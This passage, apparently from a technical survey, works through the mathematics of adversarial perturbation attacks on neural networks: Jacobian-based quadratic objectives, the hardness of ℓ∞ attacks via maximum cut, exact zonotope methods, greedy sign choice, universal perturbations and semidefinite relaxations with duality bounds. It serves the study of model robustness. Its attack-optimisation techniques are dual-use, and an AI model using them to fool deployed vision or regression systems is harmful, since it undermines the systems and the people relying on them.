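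A quadratic also appears when the attacker wants to change the output by at least a set amount. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack on a regression network as successful if the output moves by at least a threshold $\theta$. In the linear model, that means finding the smallest $\eta$ with $\|J\eta\|_2^2 \ge \theta^2$, a constraint that excludes a region around zero. This is equivalent to the problem with a fixed budget, because doubling $\eta$ doubles $J\eta$. If a perturbation of norm 1 can move the linearised output by at most $N$, the smallest perturbation that moves it by $\theta$ is the one that achieves $N$, rescaled to norm $\theta/N$. The real network's output does not scale like this, so the attacker still has to check that it moves by at least $\theta$.

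### The linear term

Balda and colleagues derive the problem from the squared loss $\|f(x+\eta) - y\|_2^2$, where $y$ is the correct output. Let $r = f(x) - y$ be the error the network makes before any attack. Substituting the linear approximation gives

$$\|f(x+\eta) - y\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \|r + J\eta\|_2^2 \;=\; \|r\|_2^2 + 2r^{\top}J\eta + \|J\eta\|_2^2 .$$

The attacker can't affect the first term, and the middle term disappears only if the network's output was exactly right. Sometimes the attacker knows $r$. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it, so the correct output is the input itself. For a colouring network, Balda and colleagues assume as before that $r$ is zero.

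That assumption is least safe when the budget is small, because the linear term shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the quadratic term in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose the correct output in the running example is $(-0.05, 0)$, so that $r = (0.05, 0)$. The perturbation $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ moves the linearised output by $(0.283, 0)$ and raises the loss by 0.108, while its negative raises it by only 0.052. With the linear term dropped, both appear to raise the loss by 0.08.

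The linear term can be kept by adding one variable. Let $t$ range from −1 to 1 and maximise $\|J\eta + t\,r\|_2^2$ over $\eta$ and $t$ together. The objective is convex, so some optimum has $t$ at 1 or −1. Flipping the signs of both $\eta$ and $t$ changes neither the objective nor the constraints, so we can take $t = 1$. The results below for the pure quadratic therefore also cover the version with a linear term, with $n+1$ variables in place of $n$.

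The linear term returns if the attacker linearises repeatedly, because after one step the network's output is no longer close to $y$, even if it started there. Balda and colleagues left an iterative version of the quadratic attack to future work for this reason. The extra variable could handle the linear term, but the attacker would have to solve a new quadratic problem at every step.

### How the norm sets the difficulty

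The largest value of $\|J\eta\|_2$ within a budget of 1 is an operator norm of the Jacobian:

$$\|J\|_{p\to 2} = \max_{\|v\|_p \le 1} \|Jv\|_2 .$$

The attack's optimal value is $\varepsilon^2\|J\|_{p\to 2}^2$. Balda and colleagues stated the regression attack in this form in their first 2018 paper. The three common budgets lead to very different problems.

Under $\ell_2$, the only constraint is $\eta^{\top}\eta \le \varepsilon^2$. The best perturbation is the eigenvector of $J^{\top}J$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, scaled to length $\varepsilon$. Standard software finds this eigenvector quickly.

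Under $\ell_1$ the allowed region has $2n$ corners, each of which changes a single input by the full amount allowed. A convex function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, so the attacker only has to find the longest column of $J$. On a grey image this is a single-pixel attack. A colour pixel has three entries, so Balda and colleagues also define an attack that can change each entry in one group by up to $\varepsilon$. They solve the problem approximately for every group and keep the best result.

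Under $\ell_\infty$ the condition $|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon$ is the same as $\eta_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, which gives

$$\max_{\eta}\; \eta^{\top}Q\,\eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2,\quad i = 1,\dots,n .$$

This is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), meaning its objective and constraints are all quadratic or linear. The $\ell_2$ attack is also a QCQP, but it has only one constraint, so it can be solved efficiently. With $n$ constraints, there is no known formula for the solution.

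| Budget | Best perturbation | Optimum | Running example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\pm\varepsilon$ on the input with the longest column | $\varepsilon^2\max_k\|J_k\|_2^2$ | 0.02 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\pm\varepsilon$ times the top eigenvector of $J^{\top}J$ | $\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$ | 0.03 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | a corner of the box | no known formula | 0.08 |

The $\ell_\infty$ value is largest partly because its region, a box, contains the other two. The box fits inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so its optimum is at most $n\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, which is 0.09 in the example. This bound requires only the largest eigenvalue, but it is exact only if some eigenvector for that eigenvalue has entries of equal absolute value.

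### Corners of the box and maximum cut

The $\ell_\infty$ optimum lies at a corner because the objective is convex in each entry of $\eta$ when the others are held fixed. Each entry in turn can therefore be moved to one end of its range without lowering the objective. The result is a corner, where $\eta = \varepsilon\rho$ and every entry of $\rho$ is 1 or −1. The problem is then to maximise $\rho^{\top}Q\rho$ over the $2^n$ sign patterns.

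The running example has eight sign patterns $\rho$. The two with all signs equal give $\rho^{\top}Q\rho = 0$, because the columns of $J$ add up to zero. The other six, such as $(1,-1,-1)$, each give 8. The linearised optimum is therefore $8\varepsilon^2 = 0.08$, which occurs at the six corresponding corners.

Since $Q$ is the Laplacian of a triangle, the same calculation solves the maximum cut problem. For any graph's Laplacian,

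$$\rho^{\top}Q\rho = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (\rho_i - \rho_j)^2 ,$$

and an edge contributes 4 if its ends have opposite signs and nothing otherwise. The best split of a triangle cuts two of its three edges, which gives 8. Six corners tie because there are three such splits and each appears twice, with the signs reversed.

For any graph, we can build a linear network with one output per edge, equal to the difference between the inputs at the edge's two ends. Its $J^{\top}J$ is the graph's Laplacian, so a fast exact method for the $\ell_\infty$ attack would also solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard. *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* (2021) gives this reason why maximising a positive semidefinite quadratic over a cube is hard. Balda and colleagues instead cite a proof by Rohn about a related norm, $\|A\|_{\infty\to1}$. The two problems coincide when $A = J^{\top}J$,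 but a hardness proof for general matrices would not by itself cover that case, so the maximum cut argument is more direct.

Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, prove that it is also NP-hard to approximate this operator norm to within any factor better than $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. (They state the result for the $2\to1$ norm, which equals the $\infty\to2$ norm of the transposed matrix.) The attacker's objective is the square of the norm, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 64% of the optimum on every instance unless P = NP. An algorithm by Nesterov achieves this ratio, so the bound is tight. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (2018) proves similar limits for budgets measured in norms between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. These proofs use specially constructed matrices, and the Jacobian of a trained network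 may well be easier.

The six corners tie only in the linear model. On the real network, $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ and its negative give 0.0759, while the other four corners give 0.0774. Since $\tanh^2$ is convex for inputs between about −0.66 and 0.66, the corner argument also holds for the real network, so 0.0774 is the true optimum. An attacker who solves the linearised problem exactly may still pick one of the two weaker corners.

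### The exact solution when outputs are few

The objective depends on $\eta$ only through $J\eta$, which has one entry per output. With $m$ outputs, $J$ maps the box in $n$ dimensions to a region in $m$ dimensions called a zonotope, and the attacker needs the point of this region furthest from the origin. That point is always a corner. A zonotope can have far fewer corners than the box has, at most

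$$2\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{n-1}{j},$$

which for fixed $m$ grows like $n^{m-1}$. In the running example $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, so the formula gives six. The zonotope is a regular hexagon, with the tied perturbations at its corners, and the two perturbations with equal signs both land at its centre.

Soltanalian and Mousavi (2026), in *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization*, note that this count underlies an exact algorithm by Ferrez, Fukuda and Liebling. Their own framework starts from a property of the best output change $y^*$: of all points in the zonotope, $y^*$ lies furthest in the direction of $y^*$ itself. If no column of $J$ is zero, the optimal perturbation therefore satisfies

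$$\eta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J^{\top}J\eta^*).$$

The equation reduces the search to directions in the output space. For any direction $z$, the corner that moves the output furthest along $z$ has the signs of $J^{\top}z$. The equation isn't enough to identify the optimum, because suboptimal corners can satisfy it too.

With two outputs, this gives a fast method. As $z$ turns through half a circle, each input's sign flips once, when $z$ is perpendicular to that input's column. The attacker sorts the $n$ angles at which these flips happen, then sweeps through them, updating the output by one column each time and keeping the longest output. Soltanalian and Mousavi ran the sweep on random problems with 750,000 variables in a median of 0.115 seconds, while trying every sign pattern took 2.68 seconds with only 24 variables.

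The maximum number of corners grows rapidly with the number of outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 entries, the zonotope has at most 6,144 corners if the network has two outputs, about 9.4 million with three, and around $10^{26}$ with ten. According to *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices* (2016), the time the Ferrez method takes to list them is the number of corners multiplied by the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the time needed to solve a linear program.

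The networks for which the quadratic attack is most natural tend to have as many outputs as inputs. Strictly speaking, the rank of $J$ matters rather than the number of outputs. An autoencoder's narrow middle layer limits this rank, but the limit is rarely low enough. For an autoencoder that compresses a 784-pixel image to about 31 numbers, the bound still exceeds $10^{54}$.

An attacker might keep only the strongest few directions of the Jacobian and solve that smaller problem exactly. Soltanalian and Mousavi bound the error this causes. If $v_r$ is the optimum for the $r$ leading eigenvectors of $Q$, the full optimum is at most

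$$v_r + n\varepsilon^2\lambda_{r+1},$$

where $\lambda_{r+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue left out. The factor $n$ makes this weak for images unless the eigenvalues fall off very steeply.

The exact method also depends on the shape of the allowed region. It still works when pixels must stay in their valid range, because the region is still a box, though no longer centred on zero. General linear constraints can make the problem much harder. *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* shows that maximising a rank-two quadratic is NP-hard even over a centrally symmetric region with flat sides. It also constructs regions in $N$ dimensions, with fewer than $2N$ sides, on which such a quadratic has at least $2^{N-2}$ local maxima with different values.

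If the attacker also models the network's own curvature, $Q$ may have negative eigenvalues. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for that case when the rank is fixed, and it allows a linear term. The algorithm must store all the zonotope's faces, corners included, so it needs much more memory than the sweep.

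### Greedy signs on autoencoders and a colouring network

Balda and colleagues considered a semidefinite program too slow for large inputs and chose the signs greedily instead. Their rule sorts the columns of $J$ from longest to shortest and gives the first a plus sign. Each later column gets whichever sign makes the running total longer:

$$\rho_k = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\Big(\sum_{j<k}\rho_j J_j\Big)^{\!\top} J_k\Big).$$

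The greedy rule has no optimality guarantee, but it never does worse than random signs do on average. Each step adds at least $\|J_k\|_2^2$ to the squared length of the total, so the final value is at least $\varepsilon^2$ times the trace of $Q$, which is the average over all corners of the box.

In the running example that average is 0.06. The rule gives the first column a plus and the second a minus. The third is perpendicular to the total so far, so either sign would reach the optimum of 0.08. But many numerical libraries return 0 for the sign of zero, and an attacker who used one without noticing this would leave the third input unchanged and get 0.06.

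Balda and colleagues tested autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a network that colours grey photographs from STL-10. For each dataset, they attacked 20 randomly chosen images and reported the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, which drops by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. They used random noise of the same size as a baseline.

On the MNIST autoencoder, the one-step quadratic attack was competitive even with attacks that linearise repeatedly. In one example, the autoencoder removed random noise but not the quadratic attack's perturbation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel, but its output became much worse when the attack changed 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. The colouring network was the most fragile: repeated linearisation lowered its PSNR by more than 10 decibels, even though the perturbed inputs looked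 almost identical to the originals.

These averages over small samples from 2018 suggest that one good quadratic step can compete with several linear ones, at least on a small autoencoder. They don't show how close the greedy signs came to the true optimum of the quadratic problem.

Later attacks on regression networks also rely on the Jacobian. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* derives its attack from the Jacobian's algebraic properties. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, study a weakness of gradient attacks on autoencoders. These attacks tend to follow directions with large singular values, which amplify a perturbation most. Layers with singular values near zero shrink the gradient as it passes back to the input, so the attack may stall at a poor perturbation and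 make the autoencoder look more robust than it is.

The proposed remedy, GRILL, maximises the product of the change in the output and the sum of the changes in the intermediate layers. If the output's gradient vanishes, the gradients from the earlier layers still give the search a direction. GRILL made attacks on five autoencoders significantly more effective, which suggests that earlier tests, including those of 2018, may have overestimated the networks' robustness.

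The quadratic attack has a related limitation. It weights each direction by the square of its singular value at $x$, so a direction in which the network's output barely changes near $x$ gets almost no weight, however much the output changes further out.

### One perturbation for many images

The same quadratic can produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes a classifier's decision on most images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, attacked a hidden layer in place of the output, on the theory that a large disturbance there would spread and change the predicted class. They stacked the layer's Jacobians for 64 images into one tall matrix and looked for the $\eta$ that maximises

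$$\sum_{j} \|J(x_j)\,\eta\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|_p = \varepsilon .$$

They call the solution a $(p,q)$-singular vector. When $q = 2$ and $p = \infty$, the problem is the QCQP above, with $Q$ summed over the images. Their main experiments used $q = 10$.

To solve it they used Boyd's generalised power method, which needs only products of the Jacobian with vectors and never the matrix itself. For $p = \infty$ and $q = 2$, each iteration is

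$$\eta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J^{\top}J\eta),$$

which is the equation that the optimal corner satisfies. In the running example, starting from $(0.1, 0, 0)$ leads to the corner $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ in one iteration, and the method stays there. An iteration never lowers the objective, but it can settle on a corner that is not the best. Balda and colleagues' linear attack on regression networks takes nearly the same first step. It starts at a small random perturbation $\tilde\eta$, because the gradient is zero at the original input, and the gradient at $\tilde\eta$ is approximately $2J^{\top}J\tilde\eta$.

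With pixel changes of up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the best perturbations changed the predicted class for 52% of 50,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50. Setting $q$ to about 5 raised the VGG-19 rate to roughly 63%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier method for universal perturbations reached about 20% with 128 images and needed around 3,000 images for comparable rates. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own perturbation did.

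A higher optimum did not reliably mean a better attack. On VGG-19, one layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while a later layer had a singular value of 1,275 and a fooling rate of 33%. The comparison is rough because the layers work on different scales, but it is a reason not to judge an attack by the value of its linearised objective.

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) added a limit on how many pixels may change. Their version of the power method keeps only the largest entries at each iteration and lowers the number kept until 5% of pixels remain. They computed each perturbation from 256 images. For comparison, they also reran the dense 2017 attack on newer networks, tuning the layer and $q$ for each. The table gives fooling rates for five of the nine networks.

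| Network | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 50.1% | 94.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 34.3% | 89.1% |
| ViT base | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13.5% | 15.2% |

The dense attack did not repeat its 60% on any of the nine. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the sparse attack could change a pixel by its full range, about 25 times the dense attack's limit of 10/255. Kuvshinova and colleagues accept that the sparse attack's extreme values may be easy to spot as outliers.

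They also found that $q = 1$ worked best for the sparse attack on every network, whereas $q$ near 5 had worked best for the dense attack on VGG-19. Neither value is 2, the exponent that makes the problem quadratic. For fooling classifiers, at least, squared length seems to be chosen for convenience, since it lets the attacker write the problem with a matrix $Q$ and relax it.

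## From the quadratic problem to a semidefinite program

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker maximises $\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta$ over a box, where $Q = J^{\top}J$. The objective is hard to handle because it contains products $\eta_i\eta_j$ of unknowns. Lifting replaces each product with a new unknown. Balda and colleagues do not write out the resulting semidefinite program, but Park and Boyd derive it for quadratic problems in general. They trace the idea to Lovász's work in 1979 and attribute its rapid spread to Goemans and Williamson's 1995 paper on maximum cut.

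### Lifting the perturbation to a matrix

Let $X = \eta\eta^{\top}$, so that $X_{ij} = \eta_i\eta_j$. The objective becomes linear in $X$:

$$\|J\eta\|_2^2 = \eta^{\top}Q\,\eta = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,\eta_i\eta_j = \mathrm{tr}(QX).$$

The constraint $\eta_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ becomes $X_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2$, which is linear too. A non-zero matrix has the form $\eta\eta^{\top}$ exactly when it is positive semidefinite (written $X \succeq 0$) and has rank one. The attacker's problem is therefore

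$$\max_{X}\; \mathrm{tr}(QX) \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2,\quad X \succeq 0,\quad \mathrm{rank}\,X = 1 .$$

So far this is the same problem in different variables. The lifted matrix doesn't distinguish $\eta$ from $-\eta$, but the two have the same linearised effect. All the difficulty is now in the rank condition, because the rank-one matrices do not form a convex set. Dropping that condition leaves the SDP:

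$$\max_{X}\; \mathrm{tr}(QX) \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2,\quad X \succeq 0 .$$

This step is a relaxation. Every perturbation $\eta$ in the box corresponds to a feasible matrix $\eta\eta^{\top}$ with the same objective value, and the additional matrices cannot lower the maximum. The new problem is much larger, since a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ free entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, the number of unknowns grows from 3,072 to about 4.7 million.

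In the running example, the objective is

$$\mathrm{tr}(QX) = 2(X_{11} + X_{22} + X_{33}) - 2(X_{12} + X_{13} + X_{23}).$$

The minus sign rewards each pair of inputs for moving in opposite directions. Three inputs can't all do this, because at least two of them must share a sign. The SDP can give every pair a moderately negative entry instead, and its optimum is

$$X^* = \varepsilon^2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(QX^*) = 9\varepsilon^2 = 0.09 .$$

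The linearised optimum was 0.08, so the relaxation gap is 0.01. This is nearly four times the linearisation error of 0.0026, since the true optimum is 0.0774.

### A mixture that no single input can realise

The eigenvalues of $X^*$ are 0.015, 0.015 and 0, so it has rank two and is not $\eta\eta^{\top}$ for any $\eta$. Park and Boyd interpret such a matrix as the covariance of a random perturbation. If $\eta$ is random with mean zero and covariance $X$, then $\mathrm{tr}(QX)$ is the average squared change in the linearised output, and $X_{ii}$ is the average of $\eta_i^2$. The SDP limits only the average of each $\eta_i^2$, whereas the original problem requires every perturbation to stay within the budget.

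For $X^*$, one such random perturbation picks each of these with probability one third:

$$(0.141, -0.071, -0.071), \quad (-0.071, 0.141, -0.071), \quad (-0.071, -0.071, 0.141).$$

Each of the three perturbations changes the linearised output by a squared distance of 0.09 and exceeds the budget at one input by 41%. But averaged over the draw, each $\eta_i^2$ is $(0.02 + 0.005 + 0.005)/3 = 0.01$, exactly the limit. The average of the perturbations themselves is zero, which leaves the input unchanged. Any mixture with a value above 0.08 must contain a perturbation outside the box, because the value of a mixture of allowed perturbations is at most that of the best one in it.

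*A Computational Study of Exact Subgraph Based SDP Bounds* (2020) describes the gap geometrically. Maximum cut is a linear problem if $X$ ranges only over mixtures of the matrices $\rho\rho^{\top}$, where $\rho$ is a pattern of signs. That set is convex, but nobody knows a manageable description of it for large $n$, so the SDP uses a larger set that contains it. With three inputs there are four different sign matrices, so the exact set is a tetrahedron, and the SDP's set has the same four corners but bulges outward between them.

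One inequality is enough to cut off the bulge where $X^*$ lies. The sum of three signs is an odd number, so its square is at least 1. Multiplied out and scaled to the budget, this gives

$$X_{12} + X_{13} + X_{23} \ge -\varepsilon^2 .$$

Every perturbation in the box satisfies this inequality, but for $X^*$ the left-hand side is $-1.5\varepsilon^2$. Adding the inequality lowers the SDP's optimum to 0.08 and closes the gap. Park and Boyd recommend this kind of tightening in general, because a constraint that is redundant in the original problem may not be redundant in the relaxed one. For images, it takes a lot of computation. Each set of three inputs has four such inequalities, one for each way of flipping signs, which makes about 19 billion for a CIFAR-10 image. With five or more inputs, even adding all of these inequalities doesn't guarantee an exact answer.

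### One more row and column for linear terms

If the attacker knows the network's error $r$ before the attack, the objective also contains $2r^{\top}J\eta$. No linear function of $X$ can express this term, since it changes sign with $\eta$ and $X$ does not. The remedy is to keep $\eta$ as an unknown alongside $X$ and relax the equation $X = \eta\eta^{\top}$ to $X - \eta\eta^{\top} \succeq 0$. This condition is equivalent to

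$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} X & \eta\\ \eta^{\top} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

This holds because multiplying $Z$ on both sides by $(v, s)$ gives $v^{\top}Xv + 2s\,\eta^{\top}v + s^2$, whose smallest value over $s$ is $v^{\top}(X - \eta\eta^{\top})v$. The SDP maximises $\mathrm{tr}(QX) + 2r^{\top}J\eta$, which is linear in $Z$. If the optimal $Z$ has rank one, then $X = \eta\eta^{\top}$ and the relaxation is exact.

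The same device keeps pixels in their valid range. If $\eta_i$ must lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then $(\eta_i - l_i)(\eta_i - u_i) \le 0$, and lifting turns this into

$$X_{ii} - (l_i + u_i)\,\eta_i + l_i u_i \le 0 .$$

*On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) points out that different descriptions of the same set may lead to different relaxations. Here an attacker could write the range as two linear constraints, $l_i \le \eta_i$ and $\eta_i \le u_i$. These would limit $\eta$ but leave $X$ unbounded, so the SDP's optimum would be infinite for any non-zero Jacobian.

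With $r = (0.05, 0)$, the exact linearised optimum of the running example is 0.108, at $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, and the SDP gives 0.112. The gap is less than half its earlier size because the linear term makes one of the six tied corners better than the others. The last column of the optimal $Z$ is $(0.1, -0.068, -0.068)$. Park and Boyd prove that this column satisfies every convex constraint of the original problem, so it is always a perturbation within the budget. It may not be a good one, and here it raises the linearised loss by only 0.080.

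*Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations* (2026) states that if the objective and all the constraint functions of a minimisation problem are convex, the last column is an optimal solution and the relaxation is exact. This result does not apply to the attack, because the attack maximises a convex function. Without a linear term, the last column can be zero at an optimum, which gives a zero perturbation, the weakest possible attack.

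### The dual, and how it proves a bound

Every SDP has a dual, a minimisation problem whose allowed solutions are upper bounds on the original maximum. To derive it, attach a weight $d_i \ge 0$ to each constraint. Any allowed $X$ has $\varepsilon^2 - X_{ii} \ge 0$, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(QX) \;\le\; \mathrm{tr}(QX) + \sum_i d_i(\varepsilon^2 - X_{ii}) \;=\; \varepsilon^2\sum_i d_i - \mathrm{tr}\big((\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q)X\big),$$

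where $\mathrm{Diag}(d)$ is the diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal. If $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ is positive semidefinite, the last trace can't be negative, because the trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices never is. It follows that $\mathrm{tr}(QX) \le \varepsilon^2\sum_i d_i$. If $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ is not positive semidefinite, some positive semidefinite $X$ makes the right-hand side as large as one likes, so those weights give no bound. The dual looks for the best weights:

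$$\min_{d}\; \varepsilon^2\sum_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q \succeq 0 .$$

(The condition $d_i \ge 0$ is automatic, since the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative entry and so $d_i \ge Q_{ii} \ge 0$.)

The bound can also be proved without mentioning $X$. For any allowed $d$ and any perturbation in the box,

$$\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta \;\le\; \sum_i d_i\,\eta_i^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\sum_i d_i .$$

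So $d$ doesn't have to be optimal, and nobody has to trust the solver that produced it, because it is enough to check that $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q$ has no negative eigenvalue.

In the running example, $d = (3,3,3)$ is allowed because the matrix $3I - Q$ has 1 in every position, so its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. This choice gives the bound $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$. Since $X^*$ reaches this value, both $X^*$ and $d$ are optimal.

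The attacker's SDP and its dual have the same optimal value for every Jacobian. *On the Rank of Extreme Matrices in Semidefinite Programs* (Pataki, 1998) gives the standard condition for this, which is that both problems have allowed solutions and at least one has an allowed solution whose matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). A small multiple of the identity is such a solution for the attacker's SDP. Solving the dual instead therefore does not increase the relaxation gap.

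The dual also shows why no rank-one optimum exists in the example. The primal and dual values agree only if the trace of $(3I - Q)X$ is zero. With $X = \eta\eta^{\top}$ this trace is $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \eta_3)^2$. The optimum also requires every $X_{ii}$ to equal $\varepsilon^2$, and three entries of $\pm 0.1$ can't add up to zero. For the four-input network with $Q = 4I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, the entries of the perturbation $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ do add up to zero, so it reaches the SDP's optimum of 0.16 and there is no gap. With five inputs and the corresponding $Q$, the SDP's optimum is 0.25 and the exact optimum is 0.24. Nesterov's 64% guarantee limits the gap for every positive semidefinite $Q$, since the exact optimum is at least $2/\pi$ of the SDP's.

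Setting every $d_i$ to $\lambda_{\max}$ recovers the earlier eigenvalue bound $n\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. The dual can give a much tighter bound when some inputs matter more than others. Suppose the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and have squared lengths 10, 1 and 1. The eigenvalue bound is then 0.30, while $d = (10, 1, 1)$ gives 0.12, which is the exact optimum. Park and Boyd show that the dual in effect searches over all ways of merging the constraints into a single weighted constraint, solves an eigenvalue problem for each, and keeps the best bound.

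Raghunathan and colleagues use a version of the dual in which any vector $c$ yields a valid bound. For the attacker's problem it reads

$$\varepsilon^2\Big(n\,\lambda_{\max}^{+}\big(Q - \mathrm{Diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0)\Big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}^{+}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Adding $\lambda_{\max}^{+}$ to every $\max(c_i, 0)$ repairs any violation of the matrix constraint. An optimiser can then adjust $c$ freely, and stopping early still leaves a valid bound. Raghunathan and colleagues lift a different quadratic, which bounds the gradient of a network with one hidden layer over the whole budget, so their result is a certificate for the network.

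The bound from the attacker's dual holds only for the linearised problem. For the single $\tanh$ unit with an input of −1, $d = 0.176$ gives a bound of 0.00176 on the squared output change, but the real unit's squared output change reaches 0.00205.

An attacker can still use the dual to decide when to stop searching. If the linearised objective is 0.08 at a corner they have found and the dual bound is 0.09, no perturbation can improve on that corner's objective by more than 12.5%.

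### When the relaxation costs nothing

With a single quadratic constraint, the SDP is exact even if neither the objective nor the constraint is convex. This follows from the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let $f$ and $g$ be quadratic functions, and suppose that $g$ is negative somewhere. Then $f(\eta) \ge 0$ wherever $g(\eta) \le 0$ if and only if some number $y \ge 0$ satisfies

$$f(\eta) + y\,g(\eta) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } \eta .$$

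One direction is immediate, since $y\,g(\eta)$ can't be positive where $g(\eta) \le 0$. The other direction is surprising, because for non-convex functions such a multiplier often doesn't exist.

The $\ell_2$ attack has one constraint, $g(\eta) = \|\eta\|_2^2 - \varepsilon^2 \le 0$. No perturbation achieves more than $v$ if $f(\eta) = v - \eta^{\top}Q\,\eta$ is nonnegative wherever this constraint holds. By the lemma, it is enough to find a $y$ such that $yI - Q \succeq 0$ and $v \ge y\varepsilon^2$. The smallest possible $v$ is $\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, which the top eigenvector attains. The lemma also covers functions with linear terms, so the $\ell_2$ attack remains exactly solvable when the attacker knows the error $r$.

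Pólik and Terlaky (2007) show in *A Survey of the S-Lemma* how to reduce a matrix of higher rank to a single vector. They write the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces $pp^{\top}$. If one piece satisfies the constraint and another violates it, they rotate the two vectors into each other until one piece meets the constraint with equality. The rotation leaves the sum of the two pieces unchanged. Repeating this produces pieces that all satisfy the constraint. At least one of them must then reach any target value that the whole matrix reaches.

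The rotation can repair one constraint at a time, but it may violate another. With two constraints the lemma needs extra conditions, and Pólik and Terlaky call an extension to three or more "practically hopeless". They give an example in three variables where no vector satisfies all three constraints and the target together. The matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, which is $X^*$ up to scale, satisfies the relaxed system. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) studies which sets of constraints make the lemma hold for every quadratic objective. The three-input box can't be one of them, because the running example is a counterexample.

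Counting constraints gives a weaker result that covers more problems. Pataki and Barvinok independently found that an SDP with $m$ linear constraints, if it has an optimum at all, has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le m .$$

Pataki's argument starts from an optimal $X$ of rank $r$, written as $V\Lambda V^{\top}$ with $\Lambda$ a positive definite $r \times r$ matrix. Each constraint is one linear equation in the $r(r+1)/2$ free entries of $\Lambda$. If there are more entries than equations, $\Lambda$ can move along some line without affecting any constraint. The objective is also constant along this line, because it is linear and an increase in either direction would contradict the optimality of $X$. Moving $\Lambda$ far enough in one of the directions brings an eigenvalue to zero, which lowers the rank of $X$ while keeping it optimal. The argument repeats until $r(r+1)/2$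 is at most the number of constraints.

With one or two constraints the bound forces $r = 1$, so the SDP is exact. An attack with separate $\ell_2$ budgets for the left and right halves of an image qualifies, as long as it has no linear term. A linear term adds a constraint, because the corner entry of $Z$ must equal 1. The $\ell_\infty$ budget has one constraint per input, and the guarantee disappears at three inputs:

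| Inputs | Largest rank the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 (running example) | 2 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 39 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 77 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels) | 548 |

Pataki's result also covers inequality constraints, counting only those that hold with equality. This doesn't help under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the constraint is tight for every input that affects the linearised output. Any such input has $Q_{ii} > 0$ and hence $d_i > 0$, and a positive weight at the dual optimum forces $X_{ii} = \varepsilon^2$.

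The number of outputs may give a lower limit on the rank. *A Class of Semidefinite Programs with rank-one solutions* (Sagnol, 2009) covers SDPs in which the objective matrix and all the constraint matrices are positive semidefinite. The attacker's SDP is of this type, so by Sagnol's theorem it has an optimum whose rank is at most the rank of $J$, and therefore at most the number of outputs. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten outputs, the limit drops from 77 to 10. For a network with one output it is 1, so the SDP is exact, but that problem already had a closed-form solution. An autoencoder or colouring network, for which the quadratic attack makes most sense, usually has a Jacobian of high rank, so the limit of 77 may be lower.

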